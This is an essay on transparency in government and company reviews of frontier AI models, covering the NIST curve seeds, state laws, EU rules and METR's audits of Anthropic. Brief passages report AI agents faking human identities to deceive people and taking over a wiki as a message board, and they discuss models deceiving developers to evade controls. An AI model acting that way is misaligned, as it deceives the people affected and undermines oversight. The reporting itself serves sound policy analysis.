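Nobody explained where the seeds came from. *How to manipulate curve standards* quotes a warning from 1999: if one curve in a million had a weakness known only to the NSA, the agency could find a weak curve by trying about a million seeds. Koblitz and Menezes thought this very unlikely. They calculated that even if the NSA could break only one curve in a trillion, the number of weak curves would be 63 digits long, and outside mathematicians would probably have noticed such a large family. But in 2017 Daniel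 Bernstein and Tanja Lange described to them a more elaborate search that would work with a far smaller family.

Attempts to find the origin of the seeds failed. In 2019 the security engineer Steve Weis filed a FOIA request with NIST, which replied that it had no relevant records (MuckRock, *Origin of FIPS 186-4 Elliptic Curves over Prime Field SEED Parameters*). The best available story was that Jerry Solinas, an NSA mathematician, had made the seeds from a joke phrase such as "Give Bob and Jerry a raise" and then forgotten the wording. Solinas died in 2023. Later that year Filippo Valsorda offered a bounty for the answer, and people began guessing phrases.

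Faridi (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* that in October 2026 an Anthropic employee gave the problem of the seeds' origin to an internal research version of Claude without mentioning the phrase, and the model solved it in under 30 minutes. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) summed up the answer as "It's just timestamps", so earlier searchers had been looking for the wrong thing. Weis was by then on the Anthropic team that claimed the bounty.

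The NSA had used drand48, a standard random number generator found on many computers, and initialized it from the clock. The agency tried each 20 bytes of output as a seed until one gave a suitable curve. In *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, Valsorda (2026) wrote a separate program that reproduced the published seeds. The seed for P-256 came from the 1,842nd attempt in a run started at 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997.

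It is still unexplained why the NSA published only about half of the seeds that would have worked. To allow for this, Valsorda supposed that the agency could have picked any second in 1997–98 and any of the first 16 suitable curves. That gives about a billion choices, far too few for the search that Bernstein and Lange described. It would be enough to find a weakness shared by one curve in a million, but that would be an enormous family of curves, and nobody has found it in almost 30 years. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 may affect these curves, but they would not change how the NSA chose them.

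### What the suspicion cost

Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, considers the old suspicion of the curves reasonable, given Dual_EC. The NSA had supplied unexplained numbers for both the curves and Dual_EC, and outsiders had no good way to tell the harmless numbers from the probable back door because they could not see how the agency had chosen them.

The speculation did limited damage. Valsorda believes it harmed confidence in sound systems, mostly among non-specialists, since few practitioners had serious concerns. Koblitz and Menezes saw no noticeable fall in the use of elliptic curves after 2013. They thought the NSA's curves were safe but still advised using others, partly because these were faster and partly "to keep everybody happy".

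There is also no sign that anyone deliberately hid the seeds' origin. The people involved seem to have forgotten it, and NIST had kept no record. If a sentence in the 2000 standard had named the generator and the start times, anyone could have checked the seeds that year. If officials now record how they choose an AI threshold, even in a classified file, a later government will at least have a record to release.

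### Where AI differs from encryption

Kerckhoffs's principle and the AES contest both support publishing the design of an AI review. A threshold needs a further safeguard because, as Dual_EC showed, a published rule can depend on a number whose origin is secret. Publishing the reasons for a threshold, or having experts outside the NSA examine them, would help outsiders judge whether the agency had set it sensibly.

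The comparison is weaker for test methods. Cryptographers could attack the AES candidates in public because a good cipher, unlike a hacking test, is just as useful after people have studied it. Anyone with a computer could try to break a candidate cipher, but only people given access by the developer or government can test an unreleased model. The AES process also took nearly five years from the first announcement to the final standard, which would be too slow for frontier models.

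Test results from an AI review would also be harder to check years later. Valsorda could confirm where the seeds came from by checking whether a program reproduced the published numbers. Officials set a capability threshold by judging which attacks to fear, and no calculation could recover their reasons if they left no record.

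## Ways of publishing part of a framework

California, New York and the European Union publish their rules for frontier AI developers but keep some of what companies report under those rules confidential. Britain's AI testers publish some of their agreements and results. A government that wanted to publish most of a review framework and keep the rest confidential could borrow from all four while avoiding some of their mistakes.

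### Public rules and confidential reports

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025 and took effect the following January. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Each must publish a "frontier AI framework", the law's term for a company's own plan for managing catastrophic risks. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, the plan must explain how the company sets capability thresholds, protects unreleased weights and manages the risks of using its models internally. A company that makes an important change to its plan must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

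When one of these companies releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. The state receives more information than the public. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use of their models, normally every three months. Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law exempts these reports from public records requests, but from January 2027 the office must produce a yearly report that combines anonymous information about the incidents.

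New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and negotiated amendments to it on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The amended law takes effect in January 2027 and follows California's closely. Unlike California's, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and requires large developers to file a statement with a new state office and help pay the office's running costs. The office must publish a list of the companies that have filed, as Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026) shows.

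The yearly incident reports may reveal less than they appear to, because both states define a critical safety incident narrowly. Three of the four kinds involve death, injury, or harm from a catastrophic risk. The laws define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The fourth kind is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The July attack on Hugging Face might not fit any of these. A state could therefore truthfully report no critical incidents in a year when AI agents broke into another company's systems.

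Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers disclose more to the regulator than to the public. The code, finished in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers of the most powerful models who sign it give the European Commission's AI Office their full safety framework and a detailed report on each model. They promise the public only summaries, and only as far as these are necessary to assess or reduce serious risks. The summaries can leave out sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken the developers' safeguards.

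California requires developers to publish a document but lets them remove passages, while the EU code has them give the regulator a confidential file and asks them to publish a summary. The European approach gives the regulator more information, but the public depends on the regulator having enough skilled staff to read the files and the will to act on them. The AI Act set August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could fine developers of general-purpose models, so the system has had little time to be tested.

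### Redactions and who checks them

SB 53 lets developers redact their published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full version for five years. The RAISE Act has almost the same wording.

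A useful description of a redaction might read: "We removed two paragraphs on how we detect attempts to copy our weights, because they would help an intruder." A reader learns that the company has such a system and can judge whether the reason is plausible. Readers learn almost nothing from a note that reads only "trade secrets." The laws allow a wide range of detail between these two, and a company with something embarrassing to hide has a strong incentive to choose the shorter note.

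The main weakness is that nobody routinely checks what companies redact. Neither law requires a company to get approval before redacting its plan or to send the state an unredacted copy. The attorney general can sue a company that breaks the law, but first needs some reason to suspect that a redaction is improper. Both laws also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. That ban might cover a redaction that reversed the meaning of a test result, but someone would still have to discover it.

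An earlier New York bill, on the State Senate website, would have let the attorney general read the unredacted safety plan on request. The legislature dropped that provision, and the redaction clause in the final law keeps only the five-year storage duty. The final act also left out third-party audits and whistleblower protections that earlier drafts had included, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Another bill published by the New York State Senate would amend the act to require large developers to hire an outside verifier every year, who would check, among other things, whether the redactions were lawful.

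The storage duty still has some value. If a model causes a disaster, investigators can compare what the company knew with what it published, and executives who expect that comparison may redact less. But it helps only after something has gone wrong.

Both states expect companies to review a safety plan passage by passage and justify each removal. The federal government has said it cannot separate any releasable passage from its seven-page framework.

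### Published drafts and private meetings

The EU code also shows how a government can negotiate with developers in private while letting the public see how the text changes. Independent experts led the drafting, and nearly 1,000 people and organisations took part. The drafters published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, took comments on each, and held separate workshops with the companies that develop the models.

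Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained in April 2025 that these workshops gave the companies privileged access. They said most other participants had to type questions into an online tool and vote for the ones they wanted answered. There was a practical case for the workshops, because only the developers could explain how they test and store their models. But a company that can discuss a clause with its drafters has more influence than a charity that sends a written comment. Outsiders also could not hear what the companies said.

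Published drafts of the EU's code of practice let outsiders see what changed. The third draft moved several risks, including large-scale illegal discrimination, from the list developers had to assess to an optional one. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act objected within weeks. Their objection failed, and the final code's compulsory list covers only weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. By contrast, nobody outside the American negotiations can tell when officials decided to exempt open-weight models, or who asked for the exemption.

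Published drafts do not show who proposed a change, so readers cannot tell from them whether the companies were responsible for this one. A published list of meetings, with a short summary of each, would have helped readers find out, and the companies could still have kept their technical details private.

### What Britain's testers publish

The British government has published the full text of its memoranda of understanding with Anthropic (February 2025) and OpenAI (July 2025). The United States did not publish the full text of the memoranda that CAISI and its predecessor signed. The British texts are short and general, and cover the use of AI in public services as well as security research. They do not set out how long the UK AI Security Institute may test a model or what happens if it finds something dangerous.

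In February 2024 the institute said it would publish a selection of its findings without proprietary or sensitive material, and keep the details of its test methods confidential so that nobody could manipulate the results. That May it published results for five models, identified by colour instead of name. Later that year it and its American counterpart published joint reports that named the models, an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The institute has also released some of its testing software for anyone to use.

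The institute has disclosed embarrassing information too. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) describes an incident report that the institute published about its own cyber testing, in which AI agents had created fake human identities and used them to deceive people. The institute could explain what had gone wrong without publishing its whole set of hacking tests. The paper also describes OpenAI agents that took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board. OpenAI appears to have known about this for months before the public did.

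The institute chooses which results to publish, so readers cannot see what is missing unless it too lists every model it has tested. Identifying models by colour instead of by name protects a company from embarrassment, but it also keeps the company's customers from learning that its model did badly.

### An outside reader of secret evidence

Anthropic has also tried letting outsiders read what it will not publish. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic explains that some safety information is commercially sensitive or would help malicious actors, so the company gives evaluators deep access and has them share their evidence and conclusions. Its longest-standing evaluator is METR, the nonprofit that examined the Hugging Face attack.

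From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that METR saw test scores for unreleased models but neither requested nor received access to the models themselves. Anthropic could refuse individual requests.

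For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR controlled the methods and conclusions, while Anthropic could redact any information that was not already public. METR kept the right to disclose that information had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. The assessment opens by reporting that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR also included a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

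Readers could still learn a lot. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but that 1.3 or three times would not be surprising. Part of the evidence was an index combining many test scores, on which progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

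Sceptical readers could therefore see how uncertain the numbers were, but those who thought 1.4 more likely than 2 could not examine the internal evidence that had helped persuade METR otherwise. According to Brinsa, METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check.

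METR's access to the private version of Anthropic's risk report also revealed a difference that readers could not have found in the public documents. The public report, released in August, put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two, while the private report's central estimate was only just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

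Both versions of the estimate may have been defensible, but the private one showed much more clearly how close the company was. Requiring companies to justify redactions might not expose this, because a company can write a vaguer sentence instead of blacking out a precise one, and someone would have to compare the two texts to notice.

An outside reader can also catch ordinary mistakes. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report, from February, it found that the company had counted a missing answer to a staff survey as a "no". METR considered the report's evidence inadequate but accepted its conclusion that the risk was very low, mainly because of other evidence.

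### When an auditor is a real check

Reviews described as "independent" can have very different terms, even between the same two organisations. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed their review entirely, though it made no redactions. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR received both the redacted and the full drafts, so it could judge what Anthropic had removed. By contrast, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that METR did not assess whether it was appropriate to leave out the non-public evidence the February report relied on.

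In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can still require some redactions.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has few staff, it has disclosed that some of them have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. The November assessment is some evidence against the harshest version of this criticism, because METR published findings that were awkward for its host. It does not show what METR would do if a finding were serious enough to make it lose the access its work depends on. A law that guaranteed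 access would remove much of that pressure. Auditors could also be funded the way New York funds its new office, with all large developers paying a share, so that no auditor depends on one company.

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) raises the more basic problem that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might escape human control. An accountant can check a company's books against settled rules, but an AI auditor has to exercise judgment, and other researchers cannot learn from that judgment unless they can see its basis. Cotra thinks auditors have a valuable role, but worries that the talk of verification has run ahead of the science. Publishing the auditor's methods would partly address the problem, even if the evidence stays secret. California's SB 813, as Becker described it in August, would require independent verification organisations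 to submit their standards and methods to the state.

Auditors can check governments as well as companies. In 2016 the British lawyer David Anderson, then the government's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, examined whether the intelligence agencies needed powers to collect data in bulk. His small team had security clearances and read about 60 secret case studies. The published report found that the case for three of the powers was proven, and that the case for the fourth, the bulk hacking of devices, was "distinct" but not yet proven. The public could not read the secret files, but it got a reasoned answer from someone outside the agencies. A similar reviewer could read the NSA's benchmark and report whether the threshold made sense. The result would depend heavily on who chose the reviewer and whether the reviewer knew enough about AI to question the agency's claims.

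### Thresholds, delays, briefings and notices

Officials could publish a framework and withhold its thresholds, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does with the number of attackers a plant must be able to resist. The danger is that the rule's scope depends on the hidden number, so the NSA could lower its threshold until ten times as many models qualified without changing the published text. Officials could reduce this problem by reporting how many models they had assessed and how many of those the rule covered.

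Because SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ operations is public, a developer can work out before spending any money whether a planned model will exceed it. A common rule of thumb estimates the operations needed to train a model as six times its number of parameters times the number of tokens, or fragments of text, in its training data. A model with a trillion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens would need about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, which is above the threshold. With 15 trillion tokens it would need 9 × 10²⁵ and fall below it, unless later training made up the difference. But computing power is a crude measure of danger, and a smaller model could be much better at hacking than a larger one. SB 53 requires a yearly review of the definition, which has to consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered.

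*Delayed release* works well when the reason for secrecy will expire. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in software, normally gives the maker 90 days to repair one. If the maker does so in time, the team waits another 30 days for users to install the repair and then publishes the details. Since July 2025, it has also announced the affected product and the deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw. Customers then know that a problem exists, and the maker cannot quietly put off the repair.

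Government delays tend to be longer and easier to extend. Executive Order 13526 requires officials who classify information to set a date or event for its release, and the default is ten years if they cannot settle on an earlier one. If officials classified the framework when they finished it and used that default, the public would get it in 2036, when few developers would care how the government tested the models of 2026. A delay protects accountability only if it is short and the release is automatic unless somebody gives a reason to stop it.

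*Briefing legislators* lets elected representatives see material that is too secret to publish, but it can also silence them. In July 2003, after a secret briefing on an NSA surveillance programme, Senator Jay Rockefeller sent Vice President Dick Cheney a handwritten letter. He was not a lawyer or a technician, could not consult staff or outside experts, and felt unable to evaluate the programme, let alone endorse it. He kept a sealed copy but could not publish it until the New York Times revealed the programme more than two years later. In the meantime, officials could say that they had briefed Congress.

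A briefing on a model's hacking ability would create the same difficulty, because few legislators could judge the tests without technical help. The briefing would work better if the committee could bring its own cleared experts, keep a copy of the document, and say publicly whether it was satisfied.

*Public notice of each decision* would bring the most benefit while revealing the least sensitive information. A notice might record that the government received a model on 1 March, designated it as covered, tested it for 24 days, approved 40 trusted partners in four sectors and asked for no changes. It would contain no test tasks or trade secrets. Officials should already have most of these facts on file, and the law firm Pillsbury (2026) advises developers to document their own capability assessments and release approvals in any case.

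Over a year, such notices would show whether some developers waited much longer than others, or whether officials often asked for changes. A single notice would not show whether a decision was right, and officials might rely on standard phrases. A notice published only at general release would also come too late for a company that wanted to be a trusted partner.

### A worked division of a framework

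The table applies these tools to a framework like the American one. The dates are proposals, and officials could justify somewhat earlier or later ones.

| Object | Best reason to withhold it | Least secrecy that meets the reason | Release date or trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talks | Negotiators need to try out offers and admit weaknesses | Withhold drafts and companies' comments; publish who met and when | Meetings within 30 days; drafts and comments when the next version takes effect, or after two years |
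| Rules | Details of how the government stores a model could help a thief | Put those details in a secret annex and publish everything else | The day officials start using the rules |
| Thresholds and tests | Developers could train on the tasks, and adversaries could learn what the NSA fears | Withhold the tasks and the exact cut-off; publish the kinds of ability tested and the scoring method | Tasks when testers retire them; cut-off when a new one replaces it, or after two years |
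| Participants | Early access makes a partner a target | Withhold partners' names; publish the developers, the selection criteria, and the number and sectors of partners | General release, or six months after partners get the model |
| Information and results | Unrepaired flaws help attackers, and trade secrets help rivals | Withhold flaws and trade secrets; publish a notice and a summary of each review | Notice and summary at general release, or after six months; flaws once repaired; trade secrets only if the company agrees |

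Where the table gives two dates, the earlier one applies. The second date is needed because the event that sets the first may never happen. For example, Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release, so a promise to name the partners at general release would never have taken effect for that model.

Suppose a developer submits a model on 1 March, the partners get it on 25 March and everyone else gets it on 20 April. A small competitor could have read the rules before 1 March and prepared its own submission. On 20 April the public would learn who had used the model early and roughly what the testers had found. Reports of flaws would follow as software makers fixed the flaws. The hacking tasks might stay secret for another year, and the training methods for as long as the developer could protect them.

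Partners' names are the hardest entry, because a developer may not want rivals to see its customer list even after the security reason has lapsed. For future reviews, the government could require partners to agree to be named later as a condition of early access. A bank that objected could wait for the general release. That condition would be unfair to partners who joined under a promise of confidentiality, so officials might publish only how many of them there were and their sectors. A hospital that still had unrepaired systems could ask for more time before being named.

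The entry for talks also has a drawback, because companies that know their comments will become public in two years may write them more guardedly, as members of the Federal Reserve's committee spoke more guardedly after 1993. But two years is a long time in AI, and publishing a developer's complaint about the storage rules for a model it no longer sells should do the developer little harm. If a comment contains a lasting trade secret, the company can redact that passage and give the reason.

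Every entry allows for exceptions, so the division depends on who grants them. If the NSA director could extend any deadline without explanation, the framework could end up as secret as it is now. Instead, the director could be required to ask a cleared reviewer outside the agency for each extension, and the reviewer could publish the number of requests, the general reason for each and how many were refused.
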